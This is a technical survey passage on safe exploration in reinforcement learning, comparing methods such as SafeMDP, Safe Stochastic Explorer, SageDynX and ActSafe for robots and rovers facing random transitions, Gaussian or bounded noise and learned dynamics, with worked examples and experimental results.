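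GoOSE and both reward-seeking methods keep SafeMDP's main assumptions. They require known, deterministic transitions, a starting set of states known to be safe, and a smooth safety function with a known Lipschitz constant or norm bound. The two reward-seeking methods also assume a smooth reward, although Wachi and colleagues' method still outperformed the alternatives in a Mars experiment where the reward jumped between 0 and 1. Errors at such sharp edges are more serious in the safety model, where they can lead to the loss of the rover rather than just some reward. In a footnote, Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs.

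## Keeping a way back when transitions are random

SafeMDP certifies a way back by finding one list of moves that leads home through safe states. That proof fails once a move can have several outcomes. For example, in a world with three states, a rover at Base can wait or drive to Bank, and both actions always work. At Bank its only action is to drive back, which takes it to Base 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it slides into Ditch and is wrecked.

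Suppose a planner keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. It finds a one-move path from Bank to Base, and both have good safety scores, so it certifies Bank. But the rover's chance of surviving each round trip is 0.99, so its chance of surviving 69 round trips is 0.99^69, or about one half.

Requiring a closed set of safe actions rules out the trip. The set that contains only waiting at Base is closed. If the agent adds driving out, the set must also include an action at Bank, and the only candidate can lead to Ditch.

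If the rare outcome is instead that the wheels spin and the rover stays at Bank 1% of the time, no fixed list of moves guarantees a return, since any number of attempts could fail in a row. But the rule "if still at Bank, drive back" gets the rover home with probability 1, after 1.01 attempts on average, and the set of all three actions is closed. So when transitions are random, a way back has to be a policy that responds to where the agent lands and covers every place it might land.

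A closed set can still trap the agent, like the skiers' valley with no lift. Roderick and colleagues therefore also require the set to be communicating, which means that for any two states in the set, some policy that never leaves it reaches the second from the first with probability 1.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider requiring a guaranteed return too restrictive for most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the system. They instead require a return with a chosen probability.

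### Home with a chosen probability

Their agent has a belief β, which is a probability distribution over the transition functions that the environment might have. It leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is safe at level ρ if there is a return policy for which

E_β[ P(the agent reaches s₀ after time T, given π_o and π_r) ] ≥ ρ.

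The inner probability accounts for the randomness of the moves, and the average over β for the agent's ignorance of the dynamics. Being wrecked and being stranded both count as failures, since in either case the agent doesn't return home. The recall is equally likely at every step, and in the experiments it comes after about 100 or 1,000 steps on average.

This is weaker than a guarantee for the whole run. The agent replans after every step, with its current state as the new home, so Turchetta and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee at every time step. With ρ = 0.98, each plan may have up to a 2% chance of failure. If the first move of every plan carried that full risk, the agent would more likely than not have lost its way back to the original home after 35 moves.

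The definition is also more complicated than one might expect. Moldovan and Abbeel defend it with counter-examples to three simpler ones.

Labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones is not enough, because safety can also depend on how often the policy visits a state or uses an action. In their counter-example, one policy is safe at level 0.8, while another that uses the same action and the same intermediate state ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. Similarly, if an action strands the agent 10% of the time, the agent is still free with probability 0.81 after two uses and 0.73 after three, so at level 0.8 the action is acceptable twice but not three times. This difficulty disappears if the dynamics are known and ρ is 1, because any action that could strand the agent is then forbidden from the start. Methods that insist on certainty can therefore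 work with closed sets.

The definition requires one return policy for the whole belief, because it is not enough for every environment the agent considers possible to contain some way home. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the way home is by the upper route in one and the lower route in the other. A way home exists in both, but the agent does not know which route it is, so setting out is intuitively unsafe.

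The remaining shortcut is to average the possible environments into a single one and plan in that. Consider a door that either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, so the chance that twenty attempts all fail is about one in a million. The actual chance that the agent is trapped is one half, however often it pushes. Averaging treats uncertainty about the door as independent randomness at each attempt, even though the door behaves the same way every time.

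### Making the constraint computable

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any safe policy exists for a given home, recall time and belief. No efficient method is known for solving all problems of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a map. Solving 3SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. On the map, each variable opens or closes passages in several places, and the agent considers every combination of values equally likely. A route home is open in at least one possible environment exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether the agent has any chance of returning requires solving the puzzle. The difficulty arises because one unknown affects several passages, and safe exploration needs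 this kind of dependence.

Their way around the problem is to plan in the averaged environment after all, but to charge the agent for its ignorance. Write P(s′) for the unknown probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The charge for taking that action is

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P(s′) − E_β[P(s′)]) ].

This correction is zero if the agent knows the probabilities, even if the outcome is highly random, and it becomes more negative as the possible environments disagree more. With these corrections included, a policy's value in the averaged environment is provably never higher than its true average value under the belief. The agent may therefore reject a safe plan, but it never accepts one that fails the original constraint.

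Say that the only way home is a passage which is open with probability 0.8, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. The true chance of returning is 0.8. In the averaged environment without charges, the agent tries until it gets through, so the computed chance is 1. The charge is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt, and the corrected value v satisfies

v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The method thus puts the chance of failure at 40% when it is really 20%. This factor of two is the same overestimate that Moldovan and Abbeel report from their own grid example.

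The calculation then splits into two parts. The agent first finds the return policy with the highest corrected value from every state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then finds the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping the corrected chance of failure within a limit. Linear programming can solve both. The outbound policy usually includes random choices between actions, which in practice sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the safest action the policy might choose.

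### Grid worlds and Mars

In the grid-world experiment, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and a failed climb leaves it where it was. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares. In one example, a move east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. An agent with ρ = 1 refuses the move, and because of the factor of two, an agent accepts it only if ρ is about 0.6 or lower.

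On randomly generated grids of 10 by 10 up to 40 by 40 squares, the agent with the safety constraint explored a larger share of the map than agents without it, because the unconstrained agents fell into places they could not climb out of and stopped exploring.

The Martian map covered 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could not climb slopes steeper than 5° or descend ones steeper than 45°. Satellite data supplied the expected height of each square and its variance, and the rover could measure heights from a distance, with more noise further away. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the agent reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of its model of the heights over 15,000 steps.

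| Safety level ρ | Entropy removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the averaged environment, without the charges, did just as badly, so the door problem also occurs in practice. Level 1 was impossible on this map, presumably because the heights were modeled as Gaussian, which means no unmeasured slope is certain to be passable. At 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing.

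Movement is deterministic in both experiments, so an agent that has learned the heights can predict exactly where each move leads. The method allows for random transitions, but these tests only measure how well it handles an unfamiliar map.

### What the belief must already contain

Roderick and colleagues point out that the agent has to know in advance a function that turns observable features of a state into transition probabilities. On the grid, this function is the rule that a climb of one level succeeds and a climb of two fails. On Mars, it is the pair of slope limits. An agent that did not know how steep a slope its wheels could manage would also need a belief about that limit and some safe observation to inform it.

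The belief must also link what the agent can observe to what it hasn't tried yet. In both experiments, the heights of different squares are independent, so the agent can't infer one square's height from another's. It can plan ahead only because it sees squares from a distance and because a square's height affects every move into and out of that square. A rover that could see only its own square would have to rely on the prior for all the squares it hadn't visited.

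The probabilities in the belief also have to be right. A policy with ρ = 0.98 might always succeed in 98% of the environments under the belief and never in the other 2%. If the true environment is one of the 2%, the rover is lost even though the policy satisfies the formula. SafeMDP's theorem, by contrast, holds for every safety function that satisfies its smoothness conditions.

### Certain return with known odds

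*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) returns to known dynamics. The agent knows the probability of every outcome of every action, but it has to learn the safety score. It does this as SafeMDP does, under the same kind of smoothness assumption, except that high scores here mean danger. The agent starts in a closed set, and another algorithm chooses its targets, as in GoOSE.

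Write S for the states already certified and I for the larger set of states whose scores pass the safety test. SafeMDP's return operator asked whether some action leads from a state into S. The version for random transitions is

r(S, I) = S ∪ { s in I : some action has P(next state in S) > 0 and P(next state in I) = 1 }.

An action now qualifies if it might bring the agent back and cannot take it anywhere unsafe. As in SafeMDP, the agent applies the operator repeatedly until the result stops changing.

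That is still not enough. Let cell 0 be home, and suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 all pass the safety test. Driving back from cell 1 leads to cell 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Driving back from cell 2 leads to cell 1 with probability 0.9 and to cell 3 with probability 0.1. The repeated operator admits cell 1 and then cell 2, because driving back from cell 2 can reach cell 1 and cannot leave I. It excludes cell 3, which has no exit.

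So the agent repeats the calculation with {0, 1, 2} in place of I. One outcome of driving back from cell 2 now lies outside the permitted set, so the agent removes cell 2. Another run leaves {0, 1} unchanged, and the agent stops. In general, each run removes states from which the agent might end up in a dead end that an earlier run identified. A planner that kept only the most likely outcomes would have certified cell 2.

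The agent can get home with probability 1 from every state in the final set, even though each step of the operator required only a probability above zero. Because the set is finite, there is a fixed number of moves within which the agent has at least some minimum positive chance of getting home from any state in it. A failed attempt leaves the agent inside the set, so it can try again. If each attempt succeeds at least 10% of the time, the probability of a hundred failures in a row is at most about 0.003%.

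The way out needs similar care, because an agent that aims for a new state may land next to it. Let R be the set of returnable states. The arrival operator is

m(S, R) = S ∪ { s in R : from some z in S, some action has P(next state = s) > 0 and P(next state in R) = 1 }.

The agent may aim for a state only if every other state it could land in is also safe and lets it return. It also applies this rule repeatedly to find states several moves away.

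As with any closed set, only the list of possible outcomes matters here, not their probabilities. The problem is much harder for an agent that has to learn this list from samples.

Shinde and colleagues tested this discrete version on a simulated ground robot. The robot had to reach a goal on a grid with 0.25-unit steps in each of eight environments with dangerous patches. A move went where the robot intended with probability 0.35, and to each of the two neighbouring diagonal cells with probability 0.325. They compared Safe Stochastic Explorer with GoOSE with an extra check on the next intended state. Over 80 trials, GoOSE reached the goal in 35% and entered an unsafe state in 65%. Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal in all 80 without entering an unsafe state.

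GoOSE planned for an outcome that happened about a third of the time, so its failures are unsurprising. With zero violations in 80 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 3.7% per trial, at 95% confidence. The noise was also easier to handle than a figure of 0.35 suggests, because the robot could miss by only one cell, to the left or right, and it had this information.

### Noise without a limit

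Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian, and a Gaussian disturbance has no largest value. If such noise acts on a robot's position, the robot has a nonzero probability of landing next on any patch of ground, however far away. A safe region with a boundary is then never closed, and the return operator rejects every new state.

Over an unlimited run, even a small risk at each step can make eventual failure certain. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, state that either there is some part of the safe region that the system never leaves, or its probability of staying safe forever is zero. They give additive Gaussian noise as an example of the second case. If the safe region is bounded, then wherever the agent is and whatever it does, its chance of landing outside on the next step is at least some fixed c above zero. Its chance of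 surviving n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. This argument fails for an unbounded region, because an agent that drifts steadily away from a single cliff, with endless safe ground ahead, faces a smaller risk at every step and may well survive forever.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove the matching result for bounded noise. They consider a system with continuous dynamics and a closed, bounded safe region, with disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a known bounded set. Some starting state then has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the region contains a nonempty set that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Even a one in a thousand chance of permanent safety therefore requires such a set. If the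 system starts outside the set, the probabilities of the disturbances still affect how likely it is to enter the set before leaving the safe region.

Real runs are finite, so an agent has some chance of finishing one safely. Suppose that at every step the nearest danger lies four standard deviations from where the agent expects to land, in one direction. Gaussian noise crosses that margin with probability 0.0000317 per step, or about three times in 100,000 steps. The chance of completing 100,000 steps without crossing it is about 4%. A robot that takes ten steps a second completes that many in under three hours.

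With a margin of five standard deviations instead of four, the same run goes from almost certain failure to succeeding about 97% of the time, so long runs can still succeed when the noise is unbounded. But the margin has to grow with the length of the run. Over ten million steps, a margin of five standard deviations fails about 94% of the time. These figures also assume that the noise stays Gaussian far out in its tails, where an engineer with a few thousand measurements has no data.

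A shrinking risk per step would help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) contains a theorem of this type: if the risks per step add up to ε, the probability of failure during the run is at most ε. The theorem assumes an invariant set, which is a set of states that the backup policy never leaves. Constant Gaussian noise in a bounded region rules out such a set and keeps the risk per step from shrinking below c.

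For limited runs, control engineers can also use a stochastic barrier function, a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. If B starts no higher than η and its expected value rises by at most b per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most η + bH. Laurenti and Lahijanian apply this to a point that starts within 0.25 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1 and takes Gaussian steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over ten steps, a well-chosen polynomial B guarantees that the point stays inside the interval with probability at least 0.8275. This bound is conservative, since the true probability is over 0.98. A crude B that equals 1 outside the interval and 0 inside gives no guarantee. Over a thousand steps, no choice of B helps, because the probability that the point stays inside is below one in ten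 thousand.

Stronger motors do not always guarantee safety either. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) shows that in continuous time, even a controller with unlimited force can keep the system safe with probability 1 only if the force grows fast enough as the system approaches the boundary. With constant noise, for example, a force proportional to 1/√h, where h measures the distance to the boundary, becomes infinite at the boundary, but the system still crosses it with positive probability.

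The other option is to assume a limit on the noise and guard against everything up to that limit. This restores closed sets, but they may be very small. If the limit is three standard deviations per step and nothing corrects the drift, the worst case after 100 steps is 300 standard deviations from the expected position, while the typical error is about 10. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) rejects worst-case limits for a similar reason. When several sources of disturbance all reach their worst case at once, they can easily overpower a humanoid robot, and the set of states from which it can provably recover becomes too small to be useful.

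### What the continuous version gives up

Shinde and colleagues also have a version for continuous positions and Gaussian movement noise, but it doesn't guarantee return, so the agent can get stuck and may not finish its task. They say they dropped the guarantee of return because complicated sets are very hard to keep track of in a continuous space without a fine grid. Gaussian noise would have ruled it out anyway, since the operators require the agent to land inside a set with probability 1.

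The arrival condition still applies, but in a weaker form. For each place the agent might aim at, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the safety score over all the places where it might land, accounting for both the movement noise and the uncertainty of the Gaussian process. It accepts the target if the mean plus β standard deviations is within the threshold. This makes a safe arrival probable rather than certain, and only for one step at a time.

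A test that uses only the mean and standard deviation can miss a rare disaster. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the score is 0 at 99% of the landing places and 10 at the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so even with β = 3 the upper bound is only 3.1 and the target passes. This is the same problem as in Bank and Ditch, where the chance of disaster was also 1%. A smooth score makes such sharp contrasts less likely, and a wide margin elsewhere helps, but the test doesn't check for the worst landing place.

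The method also trades safety for progress by multiplying β by 0.99 each time the agent runs out of targets, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a score that has a Gaussian distribution and an upper bound exactly at the threshold has about a 7% chance of being unsafe.

Shinde and colleagues ran each variant 425 times in the eight ground-robot environments. The robot took steps of 0.5 units, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32 in each direction.

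| Method | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| GoOSE, shrinking β | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, shrinking β | 88.5% | 9.9% |

Accounting for random movement helps a lot. With a fixed β, Safe Stochastic Explorer had 29 violations, and in another 97 runs it neither reached the goal nor broke the safety limit. Shrinking β led to 77 more successes but also 13 more violations. That tradeoff is good if a violation only dents the robot, but poor if it means driving over a landmine, which is one of the hazards the simulation is meant to represent.

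Shinde and colleagues blame the violations mainly on badly tuned Gaussian processes. They cut off the movement noise at three standard deviations in each direction, whereas the noise in their model has no limit. Without the cutoff, about one step in 185 would have exceeded it. The results are therefore little evidence about the extreme tails that make a Gaussian guarantee hard to give.

They also use movement noise to represent the unknown behaviour of objects, which is not random. In a simulated pantry, a robot arm has to cross a table by pushing past containers that look alike but weigh between 0.25 and 5 kg, and no container may tip by more than 18°. The arm moves in steps of 1 cm, and the designers tell it that its movements have a variance of 0.000175 or 0.0002 square metres (a standard deviation of 1.3 or 1.4 cm). But a heavy container stays heavy at every push, like the door that never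 opens. The arm partly compensates by learning a separate tipping score for each object as it goes.

In 55 trials, a version that ignored the noise got across in 36% and tipped something too far in 51%. With the smaller variance, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials and had 2 violations. With the larger variance, it succeeded in 76% and had none. The best setting depends on objects the designers have not seen, so they have to guess it.

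Shinde and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with a spatula and Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rocks and packing foam. They report one easy layout and one hard layout. The arm crossed both without tipping a can past the limit, while a controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. That controller took no account of safety, and two layouts are too few to estimate how often the method would fail on a real table.

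## Unknown dynamics treated as a smooth function plus noise

The agent in Safe Stochastic Explorer knows how likely every outcome of every action is. An agent that has to learn this from experience can easily miss a rare outcome. Many methods for continuous systems, such as cars and drones, therefore settle for a compromise. They assume that the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + w,

where f is an unknown smooth function and w is random noise of a known form.

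In this equation, f represents everything the agent doesn't know about the dynamics, and w represents all of the randomness. The agent estimates f from measurements at nearby states and actions, much as the Mars rover learned about slopes it had not driven on. It doesn't have to learn w, because the designers specify how large the noise can be or how it is distributed. The smooth function is now the transition function, and the agent usually knows the safety rule from the start. For example, an agent driving a racing car knows where the barriers are, but not how far the car will slide in a bend.

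The compromise works badly when the noise differs a lot from place to place. Suppose a car can slip by two metres on one icy patch and by two centimetres elsewhere. A single upper limit on the noise would have to be two metres, so the agent would have to allow for a two-metre slip even on dry asphalt. Some newer methods learn the form of the noise as well as the smooth function.

### Deterministic moves, learned from neighbouring ones

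The simplest case has no noise at all. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent with finitely many states and actions. Every action has exactly one outcome, but the agent does not know which. The designers give it two Lipschitz constants:

d(f(s, a), f(s′, a)) ≤ L_s · d(s, s′),

d(f(s, a), f(s, a′)) ≤ L_a · d(a, a′).

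In words, the same action from two similar states leads to similar places, and so do two similar actions from the same state.

The agent starts in an initial safe set, where it already knows how to get from any state to any other. A state counts as safe if the agent can certainly get back from it to that set. Designers therefore don't need to define a safety function, which Bıyık and colleagues say is hard to do for many robots. However, this definition doesn't count damage to the robot as unsafe if the robot can still certainly return to the set.

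Suppose the agent has seen action a′ take it from s′ to s″. The outcome of any other action a in any other state s must then lie within a distance of

L_s · d(s′, s) + L_a · d(a′, a)

from s″. Every transition in the agent's memory gives a ball of this kind, and the true outcome lies in all of them, so the agent keeps only their intersection. If some action in state s has an intersection that lies entirely inside the safe set, then s is safe too. The agent adds it and repeats the test with the larger set until nothing changes.

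Muddy Jumper, one of the test environments, shows how far this reasoning can extend the safe set. A robot on a line can jump up to 12 units either way. The ground is dry between −3 and 3. Further out, increasingly deep mud shortens the jumps, and beyond 9 in either direction the robot cannot move at all. The constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1, and the initial safe set runs from −3 to 3. Suppose the agent knows that a jump of −3 takes it from 3 to 0. Because L_s = 3, the same jump from 4, one unit further out, must end within 3 units of 0, which is inside the safe set. So 4 is safe, although the agent has never been there, and by symmetry so is −4. Now any landing within 4 units of 0 is safe, which certifies states out to 4.33. Each further round adds less, and the safe set never extends past 4.5 in either direction. To expand it further, the agent has to try a new jump and observe where it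 lands.

The agent learns only from untried actions, so it plans a route of known moves followed by one untried action whose possible outcomes are all safe. It chooses the route with the largest estimated reduction per move in the total number of possible outcomes, summed over all state-action pairs. The estimate treats all possible outcomes of the untried action as equally likely. If they are not, the agent wastes some moves but stays safe.

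In Muddy Jumper, an agent that acted at random got stuck in the mud after a few jumps. The new algorithm needed fewer actions to enlarge its safe set than either an agent that chose safe actions at random or a greedy agent that chose whichever action would immediately enlarge the safe set the most. The greedy agent did especially badly in the other environment, Hilly Jumper, where the robot makes short jumps on a slope that gets steeper and steeper. There the largest possible safe set runs from −6.6 to 6.6. The greedy agent had certified −6.2 to 1.7 when it got stuck near one end, and was still there after 2,000 actions. None of the methods certified the whole range within 600 actions.

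If the constants are right, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the whole run, with no failure probability δ. But this guarantee needs deterministic dynamics, and Bıyık and colleagues expect that extending the method to random dynamics would lose it. The method also needs a grid. Both environments are one-dimensional, with 101 and 139 sampled states. The quadrotor the paper uses as an illustration has ten state variables (three angles, six velocities and a height), so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10^20 states. The algorithm has to explore the edge of the safe set bit by bit, and that edge also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

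### From an error bound to a tube

When there is noise, the agent can fit a Gaussian process to each component of the next state. This gives it a prediction of f for every state and action, and a limit on the prediction's error. If the designers' bound on the RKHS norm of f is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error limit holds for all states and actions at once.

The limit covers only one step of a multi-step plan. After the first step, the agent is not quite where the model predicted, so the second prediction starts from the wrong place.

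A cart starts at 0 on a line, and the model predicts that it will be at 1 after one step and at 2 after two. The model's error is at most 0.1 per step, the noise is at most 0.05, and f has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2. After one step, the cart is within 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 of the predicted position, between 0.85 and 1.15. In the second step, the dynamics can stretch this gap to 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18, and model error and noise can add another 0.15. The cart may therefore be up to 0.33 from the predicted position, between 1.67 and 2.33. If there is a wall at 2.3, a cautious agent has to reject the plan, even though the predicted position is 0.3 short of the wall.

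The positions the cart might be in, step after step, form a tube around the predicted path. If ε is the limit on the model error and η the limit on the noise, the radius r_h of the tube after h steps satisfies

r_{h+1} = L · r_h + ε + η,

which gives

r_h = (ε + η)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

With the numbers above, the radius is 3.9 after ten steps and 28 after twenty. If L is 1, the radius grows by the same amount each step and reaches 1.5 after ten. If L is 0.8, it never exceeds 0.75. L depends on the dynamics and the policy together, so a policy that steers back towards the planned path can keep the tube narrow.

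Measurements reduce the model error ε but not the noise η. If the model error in the example falls to 0.05, the radius after two steps is 0.22 and the agent can accept the plan. Even with a perfect model, the radius would be 0.11.

The agent cannot estimate the tube by drawing a new model error at each step, because the unknown f is a single fixed function. It must either follow each plausible function along the whole path or assume the worst error at every step, as the formula does.

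If the noise is bounded, the tube can support a guarantee for the whole run, because the only probabilistic part is whether the error limit holds everywhere, as in SafeMDP. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded tube is certain to contain the trajectory.

Two earlier methods worked with learned models of this kind. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) defined safety through a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, something like its energy, that falls at every step under a suitable policy. If the number falls throughout the region where it is below some level, the agent cannot leave that region. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this method needs a simulator of the system, which an agent that learns online does not have. Koller and colleagues (2018) used model predictive control, in which the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the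 start of the plan and then replans. According to *ActSafe*, this method is safe during learning but takes too much computing for real-time use and does not guarantee that the agent ends up with a good policy.

### One continuous run with bounded noise

A method that can reset the agent after every episode always has a safe place to continue from. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) instead have the agent learn the dynamics in a single run without resets. They guarantee that the agent stays safe and learns enough.

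The noise must satisfy two conditions. Each of its components must always lie between −η̃ and η̃, for a known number η̃. The noise must also be σ-sub-Gaussian given everything that has happened so far, which means that it averages zero and that large values are no more likely than the standard bound for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ allows. Any noise that averages zero and stays within η̃ meets this second condition with σ = η̃, so the hard limit is the more restrictive assumption. The noise need not be Gaussian or have the same distribution at every step.

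The agent knows which states and inputs are allowed. For each component of f, it knows a bound B on the RKHS norm. At every state and action, it considers all functions within √β standard deviations of the Gaussian process prediction to be plausible, with

√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n/δ) ),

where K is the matrix of kernel values among the measured points and n is the number of state components. With B = 1, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, four components and one measurement, this gives about 4.7 standard deviations, far fewer than SafeMDP's theorem requires.

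The agent also starts in a known safe set, about which the method makes strong assumptions. The designers must supply a backup policy that keeps the agent inside the set, with some margin, for every plausible function and every permitted noise value. The set is therefore closed under the backup policy, which requires a hard limit on the noise. It must also be possible to steer the agent from any state in the set to any other within a fixed number of steps.

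To explore, the agent looks for policies whose tubes stay within the constraints and end in the safe set for every plausible function. Prajapat and colleagues call such policies pessimistically safe. From these, the agent selects one that would take it to an informative place under at least one plausible function. A place is informative if the plausible functions disagree there by at least a threshold ε_d. The agent carries out the policy, adds the measurements to its data, updates the model and repeats. It stops when no pessimistically safe policy could reach an informative place under any plausible function.

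The true dynamics may not follow the optimistic choice, so the agent may miss the informative place, but it still learns something. If it ends up close to the target, the place where it lands is nearly as informative, because the width of the plausible range changes smoothly. If it ends up far away, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the route, because the true path would have stayed inside a narrow tube if the model had been accurate all the way.

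To make this exact, let ε_c be the smallest width of the plausible range at which a measurement counts as useful, and let L_w be the Lipschitz constant of that width. The threshold is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η̃)(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)),

where H is the planning horizon. The last part is the tube formula again. If the width were below ε_c along the whole true path, the agent could miss its target by no more than the radius of the tube. But the width at the place where it landed would then be at least ε_d minus L_w times that radius, which is at least ε_c. That is a contradiction, so every run of the policy yields at least one useful measurement.

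The threshold also shows the effect of noise. With ε_c = 0.1, η̃ = 0.05, L = 1.2 and L_w = 0.5, the agent searches for widths of at least 0.265 if it plans two steps ahead and at least 2.05 if it plans ten. As ε_c approaches zero, the ten-step threshold falls only to 0.65. Prajapat and colleagues describe the final tolerance as arbitrarily small "subject to noise", and the example suggests that this qualification matters for long plans in systems where small deviations grow.

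Their first theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent satisfies the constraints at every time step and stops exploring after at most n* rounds of planning. Here n* is the largest whole number with

n*/(β γ) ≤ C/ε_c², where C = 8H/log(1 + H/σ²),

and γ is the most information that the measurements of n* rounds could carry about f. Halving ε_c quadruples the right-hand side. This is a whole-run guarantee, the same strength of promise as SafeMDP's, but for unknown dynamics with noise.

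The theorem also guarantees that, when the agent stops, it can certify a slightly longer version of any policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε, returns to the safe set, and belongs to the connected set defined below. The longer version first moves to the right starting point within the safe set and then follows the original policy. As with SafeMDP, completeness is limited to what a cautious agent could discover, so the result covers only policies reachable from already certified ones by gradual changes, with every policy in between also safe. For example, suppose a car can clear a gap at high speed but falls in at any medium speed. If there is no other gradual way to reach the fast jump, the agent will never learn that the jump is safe.

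Learning everything that can be learned safely is slow, so Prajapat and colleagues add a second algorithm, SageDynX, which explores only as much as a task needs. It computes the highest reward possible under any plausible function and the reward it can already guarantee. When the two differ by no more than Kε, where K is a constant larger than 10, the agent stops exploring and uses the policy it has. Until then, it keeps collecting measurements, preferably near the route that looks best. It always has a certified way back to the safe set but usually does not need to take it. A second theorem guarantees safety throughout and a nearly optimal policy at the end, assuming also that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within ε_c.

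The paper also proves a lower limit on how many measurements any method needs. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, SageDynX comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. The gap is larger for the Matérn kernel, which describes rougher functions.

Checking every plausible function is impossible in practice, so the implementation draws a finite number of functions from the Gaussian process to cover the tube and restricts the search to simple policies. Prajapat and colleagues report that, in tests on autonomous car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects, the agent quickly approached optimal behaviour without compromising safety.

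### Gaussian noise and a limit on expected cost

ActSafe uses the same equation, and its agent also knows the safety rule but not f. It differs in its noise w, which ActSafe assumes is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has the same known variance σ² in every direction and every state. According to the paper, the framework extends to noise that varies between states and to sub-Gaussian noise.

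Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the method cannot guarantee that the agent will never enter a forbidden region. It instead guarantees a limit on expected cost. The agent acts in episodes of T steps, and every episode starts from the same state. Each step has a known cost between 0 and a maximum C, and the policy for each episode must keep the expected total cost within a limit d.

Under the main theorem, the policy satisfies this limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for SageDynX, although As and colleagues describe the agent as safe during all episodes. The δ accounts only for the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong. Even if they are right, noise can push a single episode over d, and the risk of a crash accumulates over episodes. The designers cannot set d to zero, because under Gaussian noise every policy has some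 chance of landing in a costly region.

The method also assumes that the designers know a bound on the RKHS norm of f and Lipschitz constants for f and the cost. The cost therefore has to rise gradually near an obstacle rather than jump from 0 to 1 on contact. The agent starts with a set of policies that meet the limit instead of a safe set of states. These policies might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

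To enlarge this set, the agent takes a certified policy π′ and computes P(π′), its highest expected cost under any plausible function. A new policy π qualifies if P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d, where D limits how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from one policy to the other:

D(π, π′) = E[ Σ ( min(L_c · Δ, 2C) + T · C · min(L_f · Δ/σ, 1) ) ].

Here Δ is the distance between the actions that the two policies choose in a state, and the sum runs over an episode under π′. The first term covers the direct change in cost at each step, and the second covers the change in where the agent goes next.

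Because σ appears in the denominator, more noise makes the policies count as more similar. Gaussian noise blurs the outcome of every action, so if two actions aim at points much closer together than σ, the agent lands in nearly the same places either way.

The rule allows only tiny changes. Let L_c, L_f and C all be 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 1, and suppose the certified policy has a highest expected cost of 0.5. A new policy that differs from the certified one by the same amount in every state may then differ by at most 0.0005 for episodes of ten steps, and by at most 0.000005 for episodes of a hundred steps. Long episodes are also a problem for the theorem's other half, which gives the number of episodes the agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. That number depends on T⁶, so doubling the episode length T multiplies that factor by 64.

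As and colleagues concede that the exact algorithm is hard to implement, so they use it as a guide to a simpler one. The simpler version drops D and accepts any policy whose highest expected cost under the current plausible functions is at most d. These policies are still safe if the true f is one of those functions. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent chooses policies that take it where its model is most uncertain, which improves the model and lets it certify more policies as safe. After that, it pursues the reward. An agent that pursued the reward from the start might never learn enough to certify the best policy.

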